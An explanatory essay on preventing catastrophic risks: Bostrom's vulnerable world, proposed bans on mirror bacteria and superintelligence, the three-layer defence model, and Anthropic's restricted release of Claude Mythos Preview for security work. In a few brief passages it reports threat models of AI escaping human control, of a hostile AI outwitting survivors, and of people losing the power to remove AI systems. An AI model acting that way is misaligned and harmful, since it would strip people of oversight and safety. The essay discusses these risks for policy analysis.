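Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, applied the argument about factories to civilisation as a whole. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argues that most existential risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity. Humanity has survived asteroids, eruptions and natural plagues for hundreds of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to end it in the next hundred, but it has no comparable record of surviving technologies that do not yet exist.

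His case for giving such risks priority rests on how many people might live later. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a population of a billion people who each live for a century, about 10¹⁶ people are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one part in 10⁸, would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Anyone who gives future people less weight, or distrusts multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, will get a much smaller figure. The calculation also doesn't favour any method of reducing the risk, so a vaccine stockpile that lowered it by the same amount as a ban would be worth just as much.

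In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom calls the world vulnerable if there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation unless it changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. He sorts the dangerous technologies by how they would do their damage.

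| Type | How the damage happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cheaply cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states can devastate the world and have reason to | Weapons that let whoever strikes first disarm the other side |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many actors each do a little harm for their own benefit | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one |
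| 0, "surprising strangelets" | Researchers cause a disaster that nobody expected | A physics experiment that destroys the planet by accident |

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would welcome mass destruction. He doubts that either restricting technology or changing people's motives would be enough by itself. General protection, he argues, requires closing both gaps in governance, with preventive policing against cheap weapons of mass destruction and effective global governance against arms races and diffuse harms.

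The policing would have to be extremely thorough. If, hypothetically, one person in a million would use a nuclear weapon that was easy to make, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and a police system that stopped 99% of them would miss 80. Bostrom's example of a system that might be enough is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers intervene when it raises an alarm.

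In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is moving the world towards easy mass destruction and stressed the dangers of relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He describes what a government would need if there were one, which is a weak basis for watching everybody now.

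### Mirror-image bacteria

Since 2024, mirror bacteria have been a concrete candidate for a technology that people should never create. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned against building these bacteria, whose molecules are all mirror images of the normal ones. Synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala had herself worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most of the 38 scientists who issued the warning had at first doubted that the danger was serious. People rarely argue against their own research programme, so the warning is more credible than one from outsiders, though this doesn't make the biology certain.

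Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from "right-handed" units and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. Evolution could not switch this handedness, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every large molecule at once. Mirror life, in which the handedness is reversed, will therefore not exist unless somebody makes it, so the hazard depends entirely on people's decisions.

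A mirror bacterium would work internally like its ordinary counterpart, but other organisms would have trouble recognising it or breaking it down. Immune cells detect microbes by their molecular shape, and they cut up foreign proteins to show the pieces to other cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. A healthy immune system clears the small numbers of bacteria that constantly enter the body through damaged skin and the gut lining, but Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria could go on multiplying.

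The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could use fewer nutrients, but some common nutrients have no handedness, and many bacteria can grow on those alone. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out that mirror bacteria would become an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

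They do not think that any defence would be sufficient. Most antibiotics are handed too, so they would probably not work against mirror bacteria. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization says that new drugs and vaccines are possible but would be very difficult to make quickly and distribute around the world, and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. Farmers might plant resistant wheat, for example, but nobody could protect a whole forest that way. In terms of the risk equation, most of the living world would be exposed, vulnerability would be high almost everywhere, and people could change neither by much, which leaves the hazard as the only term to act on. If this analysis is right, mirror bacteria belong to the small class of hazards that even Liu and colleagues, who otherwise stress vulnerability,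 would act on directly.

Safer versions do not solve the problem either. Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but mutation or human error could defeat this safeguard, and accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories. Building the first organism would be the hard step, and after that somebody else could remove the safeguard or copy the method without it.

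Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that governments not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders not support it. They would also bar anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and they suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of some mirror-image building blocks of DNA and RNA. They want no new limits on individual mirror molecules, which resist breakdown in the body and may make long-lasting medicines. They expect few benefits from the bacteria themselves, mainly the production of molecules that chemists can make in other ways. As a precaution, they suggest research on detection and countermeasures that does not involve building the organism or its key precursors.

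They estimated that the necessary technology was at least a decade away, and two of them, writing for Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Little money is at stake so far. The US Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2025) counted two federal grants from 2019, worth nearly $4 million in total. It also reported that some researchers thought a moratorium was premature.

Scientific bodies have since mostly sided with the warning. At a British roundtable in January 2025, summarised in the UK government's *Mirror life*, experts stressed the need to separate research on mirror components from work on anything that can replicate itself. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which scientists behind the original warning convene meetings. The workshop's proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record the discussion but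 do not give the academies' own verdict. *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026 by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines. Much of this is endorsement rather than independent testing. WHO's answers, for example, follow the *Science* article closely.

Governments have acted mainly through funding. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. It notes that stopping such work by all American entities, including privately funded ones, would take further legislation.

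Academics at the National University of Singapore write in The Straits Times's *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that a UNESCO bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, but no binding worldwide ban exists. They concede that many of the risks are extrapolations, and that nobody could confirm some of them without making the organism. Scientists also disagree about where to draw the line on the path to a mirror bacterium, because the techniques that would enable it also produce useful molecules.

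Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, give the most explicit argument for acting early in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026). They reason that governments cannot wait and adapt, because there would be few reliable warning signs, and cannot react afterwards, because it might already be too late once the first experiment succeeds. The trial and error that Wildavsky favoured would fail here. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues also doubt that everyone would hold back voluntarily, because some scientists may reject the warnings or trust their own containment, and a government might imagine that it could control mirror life as a weapon.

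### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that applies the same reasoning to AI. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

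All four premises appear to fit superintelligence. It will not exist unless somebody builds it, and only a few companies can afford to try. People might be unable to defend themselves against a system that outthinks them, and those who never agreed to the risk would share it. Like the warning about mirror bacteria, the statement places the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

The comparison between mirror bacteria and advanced AI is weaker in two respects. First, a complete mirror genome is an identifiable object with few other uses, whereas AI systems become more capable by degrees, and a system just below the forbidden level may be a very valuable product. The signatories did not say how an inspector would recognise that level. Second, mirror bacteria offer little that chemists cannot get elsewhere, while many people expect advanced AI to bring great benefits in medicine and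 science. If the fears prove wrong, banning advanced AI could therefore mean losing far more than banning mirror bacteria would. Enforcing even a pause in AI training also raises problems.

The ban could also be hard to lift. Scientists might need experience with very capable systems before they could agree that superintelligence was safe, and the ban would limit that experience. Supporters can reply that much of the research is possible on weaker systems, just as Adamala and colleagues propose to study mirror molecules without making a mirror cell. People disagree about whether results from weaker systems would carry over to more capable ones.

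### Surveillance and concentrated power

The best-known criticism of Bostrom's remedies is *Democratising Risk* (2021) by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who themselves work on existential risk. They argue that a small and unrepresentative group has shaped the field around its own hopes for technology, and that its proposals could do serious damage if governments adopted them. A tyrant can use surveillance as effectively as the police can, as Liu and colleagues also warned, and governments tend to keep the powers they acquire in emergencies. A worldwide surveillance state might become a permanent tyranny, which Bostrom would count as an existential catastrophe.

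Bostrom calls his argument a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that counts in its favour but that other reasons may outweigh, and he acknowledges the danger of despotism. This answers the charge that he simply recommends a panopticon, but it leaves open how a government should weigh an uncertain technology against the well-documented abuse of police powers.

Cremer and Kemp also object that Bostrom gives up too quickly on slowing or stopping particular technologies, which seems less drastic than monitoring all of humanity. Their objection is therefore to policing everybody, and it leaves room for restraining a few producers. The amount of surveillance needed for prevention depends on how many people could make the hazard. Checking a handful of suppliers for orders of unusual mirror-image chemicals would hardly affect ordinary people, while catching anyone who might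 build a bomb out of glass and a battery would require monitoring every home.

Restraint can still concentrate power if it exempts the strong. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their weapons while the others promised never to acquire any, and an agreement that reserved superintelligence for one government or company would be at least as unequal. A prohibition that binds everyone gives nobody the forbidden technology, although somebody still has to enforce it. Kalra and colleagues favor this approach for mirror life. They want the United States to commit to not developing it, even if it suspects others are, and to work openly with China, because secrecy would invite the competition they want to avoid.

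The narrow kind of control may not last. The UN's scientific advisers expect further progress to make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would let more people attempt it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium, according to The Straits Times. If three laboratories can make a hazard today and three thousand can make it in twenty years, control at its source will fail without more inspectors, more intrusive oversight and more cooperation between states.

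### Knowing what to forbid

Wildavsky's objection that people rarely know in advance which dangers are real also applies to prevention at the source. Biologists recognised the danger of mirror bacteria before anybody could make them, but such foresight has been rare. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known whether a bomb would take a huge industry to build or could be made at home. Bostrom's accidental disasters are even harder to prevent this way, because by definition nobody foresees them. A government that tried to forbid every technology that might turn out to be a black ball would forbid much of science.

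Defenders of prevention can accept this and limit their claim to dangers already identified. Gérard Escher, an adviser at GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, argued for clear, narrow red lines rather than global frameworks that try to anticipate every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A narrow line on mirror bacteria does nothing about unknown hazards, for which the case for general preparedness is still stronger.

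A ban may also be worthwhile when its supporters are probably wrong about the danger. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and a ban that is sure to prevent it would give up 1 unit of benefit. The ban is worthwhile if the chance of disaster without it exceeds 0.1%. If the ban would give up 100 units of benefit, the chance has to exceed 10%. A small probability of disaster is therefore enough to justify banning mirror bacteria, which offer little benefit. The case for banning advanced AI, which may offer a great deal, depends much more on the probability of disaster, and experts' estimates of that differ enormously.

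## The case for combining layers of defence and using restrictions to buy time

A ban on a known danger does nothing about unknown ones, and general preparedness may be too slow against a threat that spreads quickly, so some researchers would fund both. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a way to decide how much to spend on each. In its framework, a threat must pass three layers of defence to cause human extinction.

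Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global once it has started, and includes preparations such as plans for containing an epidemic. Resilience, which in this model means only the last layer, keeps some people alive and able to rebuild after a global catastrophe. Most harmful events never get close to the last layer, because people usually notice that an activity is hurting them and stop it, or cooperate to limit the damage. If both fail, people still live all over the planet, and some groups live in isolation for months at a time or store several years' food.

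Prevention at the source belongs to the first layer, while most of what disaster planners do about vulnerability belongs to the other two.

### The arithmetic of three layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give each layer a probability of failing within some period, for example by 2100:

- *c* is the probability that a threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe.
- *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened.
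- *e* is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction, given that it has happened.

The probability of extinction from that threat is the product of the three:

**p = c × g × e**

Because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities, the equation holds even if the layers tend to fail together. As in the risk equation, halving any one factor halves the product.

Suppose that a threat has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe (*c* = 0.02), that half of such catastrophes become global (*g* = 0.5) and that one global catastrophe in a hundred ends in extinction (*e* = 0.01). Then *p* is 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

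| Change | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Halve *c* | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Halve *g* | 2% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Halve *e* | 2% | 1% | 0.005% |

Halving any of the three factors gives the same figure in the last column. But equal cuts in percentage points have different effects. Taking one point off *c* halves the chance of extinction, while taking one point off *g* lowers it by only 2%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with the money they have.

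The answer changes if the later layers are weak. With *c* still at 0.02 but *g* and *e* both at 0.9, *p* is 0.0162, about 160 times higher than before. A large effort that cut *g* to 0.8 would lower *p* by 11%, to 0.0144. Halving *c* would halve *p*, to 0.0081. To match that through response alone, planners would have to cut *g* to 0.45, which means stopping 55% of catastrophes instead of 10%.

Prevention at the source is therefore the best investment when the later factors are close to 1 and hard to reduce. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use asteroids as an example of a hazard with one factor that can't be reduced. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, nobody can keep the damage local, so they would spend nothing on that layer and divide the money between deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. A hostile AI might defeat the last layer too, because, as they point out, somebody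 who is deliberately trying to kill everyone can anticipate the survivors' plans, which an asteroid can't do.

A factor near 1 has the most room to fall, though, and is not always hard to reduce. If cheap masks and clean indoor air could cut *g* from 0.9 to 0.1, they would reduce the risk far more than halving *c* would. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say only that it "may be much harder" to bring a probability near 100% down to 50% than to halve a small one. Whether that is true of engineered pathogens and AI depends on how well particular defences work, which the equation does not determine.

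The equation can also overstate the benefit of prevention. Suppose the 2% chance of a catastrophe consists of a 1.5% chance of an attack by amateurs, which would become global one time in ten, and a 0.5% chance of an attack by experts, which would become global nine times in ten. The chance of a global catastrophe is then 0.6%. Security checks that stop two-thirds of the amateurs and none of the experts would halve *c*, but would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe only to 0.5%. Prevention often stops the easiest cases first, so the threats that get through are likely to be worse than average.

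### Why they would fund all three layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers, because each becomes more expensive to improve as the cheap measures are used up. This argument depends on having a large budget. Suppose, for illustration, that the first halving of *c* costs $1 billion, of *g* $2 billion and of *e* $4 billion, and that each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the last. A budget of $5 billion would then reduce the risk most by halving *c* twice and *g* once, with nothing spent on *e*.

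- With $1 billion, the best choice is to spend everything on prevention.
- With $5 billion, it is best to halve *c* twice and *g* once, which cuts *p* to an eighth and leaves nothing for resilience.
- With $17 billion, it is best to halve *c* three times, *g* twice and *e* once, which cuts *p* to a sixty-fourth.

The relevant figure is total spending on a threat by all funders, so a foundation with a small budget may do best to put all of it into whichever layer of defence others have neglected.

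Critics of the paper have objected that extinction is too narrow a measure. In the first example, halving any factor has the same effect on extinction, but halving *c* also prevents half of the catastrophes that would have killed people without ending humanity, while halving *e* prevents none of them. Societies also rely on prevention far more often than on shelters. Anyone who cares about ordinary deaths as well as extinction should therefore move money towards the earlier layers, and towards prevention most of all. The objection is weaker for people who share Bostrom's view of future generations, since for them extinction outweighs everything else.

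Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn that some events weaken all the layers at once without threatening extinction themselves. A regional war, for example, could stop governments cooperating on an epidemic. They compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights to this one that planes had to use the same runway for taxiing and take-off, which removed the usual safeguard. Reducing such dangers strengthens every layer, so it fits the thinking of Wisner and colleagues better than banning any one hazard does.

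### Restrictions as a way to buy time

The three-layer equation leaves out time. A restriction that is bound to fail in two years looks nearly worthless as a way to stop a hazard for good, but it may be very valuable if people spend those two years building defences.

For AI, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, distinguish "capability-modifying" measures, which affect what AI systems can do and who can use them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm once a capability has spread. They compare capability-modifying measures to cutting carbon emissions and adaptation to preparing for a warmer climate. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect capability-modifying measures to become harder as training costs fall. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed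 to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 needed.

Bernardi and colleagues classify adaptations by the point at which they interrupt the harm. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, police can make the attempt riskier by tracking and prosecuting them (avoidance), engineers can repair the grid's software so that the attempt fails (defence), and hospitals can install backup generators so that a successful attack kills fewer people (remedy). Governments would repeat a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep this cycle going "resilience", a different meaning from the one the word has as the last layer of the three-layer model.

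They recommend staged release, in which a company opens a new system to larger and larger groups, because it gives others time to adapt. They concede that the cycle may be too slow for AI. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and some damage from AI could become irreversible before the cycle is complete. In one of their examples, people gradually hand important decisions to AI systems. The proposed remedy includes removing harmful systems from power, but this assumes that people still have enough power to remove them.

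In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner centres her strategy on buying time. She argues that falling costs are a problem mainly for a government trying to control a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help terrorists engineer smallpox. She compares that government's position to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

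She therefore proposes using the gap between the most advanced models and those that anyone can get as an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks she suggests training the operators of power grids and water systems, building the best models into defensive software, and planning for recovery. For biology she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She presents these suggestions as a non-specialist's sketches.

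Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. Let *B* be the months needed to build a defence, *F* the months of warning before a capability first appears, and *L* the months between its first appearance and its wide availability (the adaptation period in the strict sense). If work starts with the warning, society is exposed for *B* − *F* − *L* months. With 18 months to build, three months' warning and a year before the capability spreads, people are exposed for three months. Three more months of delay or warning would close the gap. If the defence takes five years, the same three months reduce the exposure only from 45 months to 42. If nobody starts work until the capability has spread, neither the warning nor the delay shortens the exposure.

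Toner does not claim that the strategy will always work. Several new threats might arrive at once, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already released better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that are smarter than humans and escape human control, since nobody has experience of that. For that risk, she is more open to measures aimed at the most advanced systems, such as limits on exports of the chips needed to train them.

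Competition can use up the time that restrictions provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race between countries to build AI as capable as the best humans would leave less room for careful release and for society to adjust. Staged release also does little about the risks of companies using their systems internally beforehand. Lawfare, a national security law publication, warns that these might include some of the most serious future risks.

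### A test of the idea in 2026

Nolan (2026) reported that on 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of technology and security firms access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic feared that the model could make large cyberattacks easier. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page introducing the programme, the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, security holes unknown to the software's makers. Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight other outside partners joined at the launch, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 further organisations. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

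In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison understood the restriction as Toner would, as a way to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic gave the same reason in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May. It wrote that models with similar skills would soon be more widely available and that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. It intended to release such models generally once it had those safeguards, so the restriction was meant to be temporary. Its value depends on how people used the time.

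Large companies used Mythos Preview. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By November, Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes since the start of the year, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft attributes the volume to AI, but the count doesn't show how much came from Mythos Preview, and companies also had other models.

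Open-source projects fared worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 fixes, or 6% (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Claude models had by then identified 37,966 possible flaws, so maintainers had not yet heard of most of them. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. In May, some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write fixes.

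Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is more critical. He counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The ledger and the dashboard evidently count different things, since the dashboard's total rose by about 200 over the same period. Neither figure is large compared with the number of reports. Some of the unfixed flaws may matter little. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

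VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a low share is normal, since the US government lists only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 as known to be exploited. The share would also be low if defenders had found the flaws before attackers did, so it doesn't show whether the threat was exaggerated or the defence succeeded.

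A more damaging criticism is that the head start may have been short. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. In Anthropic's favour, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. But other people are clearly finding some of the same flaws. Garrity counted more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger, and the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, say that researchers have independently discovered flaws that AI tools had already identified. If attackers can find those flaws with models they already have, restricting one model gives defenders little extra time.

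Publishing a fix starts a race between attackers, who can now see where the hole was, and users, who remain open to attack until they install it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported in November that Google had found attackers using an AI agent to turn a newly released fix into a working attack with no human involved. Anthropic's dashboard counts fixes that maintainers have released, which doesn't show how widely users have installed them.

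The restriction seems to have helped organisations with engineers ready to act much more than it helped volunteers. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as in donations. Credits can pay for a model to find security holes and draft repairs, but they don't give unpaid maintainers more time to check the results. The size of the benefit remains uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. The case also provides no evidence about the last of the three layers, because the harm at stake was mostly theft and disruption, not extinction.

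The same few months of delay would achieve much less in biology. A programmer can repair a software flaw in days, and Anthropic put the average for serious ones at two weeks, but building a factory for protective equipment or developing a new vaccine takes far longer.

### How one layer can weaken another

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that their layers may interact but leave this out of their model. They give the example of a pandemic in which travel restrictions slow both the spread of the disease and research on a treatment.

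In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. A burglar alarm provides self-protection, and a sprinkler system provides self-insurance. Suppose a factory has a 2% chance of a fire that would cost $1 million, an expected loss of $20,000. Halving the chance of fire is worth $10,000, but only $5,000 if the owner has already installed sprinklers that halve the damage.

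The same holds for the three layers. Halving *c* halves *p*, but this removes less risk if better shelters have already made *p* small. Progress on one layer therefore doesn't change how planners should divide a fixed budget, but it reduces the value of the next improvement. A government that has built good defences has a sound reason to spend less on prevention, although its feeling of safety is not a sound reason in itself.

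Ehrlich and Becker also found that insurance bought from a company need not make people careless, and can encourage them to take more precautions if doing so lowers the premium. An insurer that covered laboratories for accidental releases could charge less to those with better containment, or refuse to cover the most dangerous work. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest insurance for this purpose. But insurance, like damages, can't cover a loss the size of a pandemic.

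Climate policy offers the closest precedent for the fear that defences will undermine prevention. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". Many environmentalists avoided discussing adaptation for years because they thought that talk of sea walls would weaken support for cutting emissions. The psychologist Amanda Carrico and colleagues tested this in survey experiments published in 2015, and found no general drop in support for cuts among Americans who read about adaptation. That is reassuring about public opinion, but it doesn't show how governments behave when both policies compete for the same money. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance, so it has not taken most of the money.

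The climate evidence may not carry over to AI, where a few companies create the hazard and have much to gain from the argument that society should adapt. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million from releasing a model, with a 10% chance of causing $200 million in damage that it would have to pay for. Its expected liability is $20 million, so it holds the model back. If taxpayers fund defences that cut the damage to $50 million, the expected liability falls to $5 million and the company releases the model. This may be a good outcome, since the benefit now exceeds the expected harm, but the company keeps the gain while the public has paid for the defences. If the company did not have to pay for the damage, it would have released the model even without the defences.

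Restrictions can also crowd out defences, because officials who trust a ban may see no need for stockpiles. They can keep useful tools from defenders too, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing knowledge of viruses from an AI model, which might hinder terrorists but also students and scientists who work on disease. Project Glasswing tried to avoid this problem by giving defenders access first, but this meant choosing which defenders to include. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. A hospital or water company without access still depended on others to find and repair the flaws in its software.

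## Whether disaster risk reduction already includes prevention at the source

Many disaster specialists would say that disaster risk reduction already covers every way of making a disaster less likely or less harmful, including stopping a hazard at its source. Dividing a budget between prevention, response and resilience assumes that these are different kinds of work, which different people might favour, and these specialists would reject that assumption. In their view, reducing vulnerability and preventing hazards are parts of the same work, so there is no real choice to make between them.

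### What the UN texts cover

The UN's wording supports this view well. The UN counts human activities among hazards, and UNDRR's *Prevention* defines prevention as "activities and measures to avoid existing and new disaster risks". A government that refuses to let anyone build a dangerous virus avoids a new risk, which is disaster prevention by this definition.

The Sendai Framework explicitly covers technological and biological hazards, and its goal begins "Prevent new and reduce existing disaster risk". By putting new risk first, governments went beyond the usual work of protecting people from existing dangers.

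In their 2012 article *The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*, John Lewis and Ilan Kelman contrasted disaster risk reduction with "disaster risk creation", the ways in which people produce risk, often for their own gain and at others' expense. A programme that strengthens a few hundred houses achieves little if developers are putting up thousands of weak ones nearby. Lewis and Kelman wrote mostly about how processes such as displacement, discrimination and corruption create vulnerability. But a company that builds a dangerous product creates risk just as plainly, and the remedy they point to, confronting whoever creates the risk, is the same.

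The texts give less guidance on what to do about a hazard. The rest of Sendai's goal lists many kinds of measures, from legal to technological, that "prevent and reduce hazard exposure and vulnerability to disaster". "Hazard exposure" here means exposure to hazards, so the sentence is about reducing exposure and vulnerability, not the hazard itself. UNDRR's *What is the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction?* describes the measures as also addressing a "hazard's characteristics", but in the framework itself that phrase comes under the first priority for action, which is about understanding risk.

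The UN's notes on prevention also focus on vulnerability and exposure. Where some risks can't be eliminated, they describe prevention as reducing both until no risk of disaster remains. Their examples include vaccination, seismic design, dams and embankments, and rules against settling in high-risk zones. A dam comes closest to prevention at the source because it changes the flood, but none of the examples involves giving up an activity that produces a hazard.

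The definitions of disaster risk reduction allow prevention at the source, but for climate change, the largest human-made source of disaster risk, governments left that job to a different treaty. At Sendai, they described climate change as a driver of disaster risk, to be addressed while "respecting the mandate" of the UN's climate convention. Disaster planners were to deal with floods and heatwaves, while climate negotiators dealt with emissions.

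### What the UN disaster office has said about technology

UNDRR has since described both existential risk and technological hazards as "within the scope of the Sendai Framework" in its summary of *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a 61-page study of biotechnology and AI. The study argues that technology now changes too fast for those who govern risk to keep up, and that the harm it can do is no longer small next to its benefits.

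UNDRR had asked the Simon Institute, a Geneva non-profit that works on global catastrophic risks, to write the study, which contains 30 strategies for governing advances in AI and biotechnology. The official midterm review of Sendai cited the study several times in 2023. It also mentioned advanced AI and synthetic biology that could be used for medicine or weapons, two subjects that disaster officials had rarely discussed. Max Stauffer, the institute's co-head, was also the lead writer of UNDRR's 2023 briefing on hazards that could escalate, and the institute paid for the briefing's survey. Because of this overlap, the study and the briefing are weaker evidence of a change of mind inside the UN than two independent publications would be, though UNDRR published both.

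Stauffer and colleagues based the briefing's list of ten hazards on 254 survey responses from experts in groups linked to UNDRR. The ten were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict, and the environmental damage it causes

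Of these hazards, only the volcanic gases are wholly beyond human influence. If these hazards matter most, a field that concentrates on exposure and vulnerability leaves out much of what it could do.

The survey is a rough measure, however. Stauffer and colleagues chose the ten hazards by how far respondents agreed with each other, so the list includes both algal blooms and nuclear winter. All 26 people who gave a view on armed conflict thought it could escalate, while those who gave one on flash floods split 38 to 39. Stauffer and colleagues also suggested that a planned update of the UN's catalogue could address the absence of climate change and AI.

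According to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), the 2025 update lists 281 hazards, down from 302. UNDRR and the International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) summarises the main changes, which include sections on monitoring and on how hazards interact, general profiles for families of similar hazards, and a numbering system with room for additions. AI is not among these changes. One of the 281 profiles could still mention it, but nobody presented it as a new entry.

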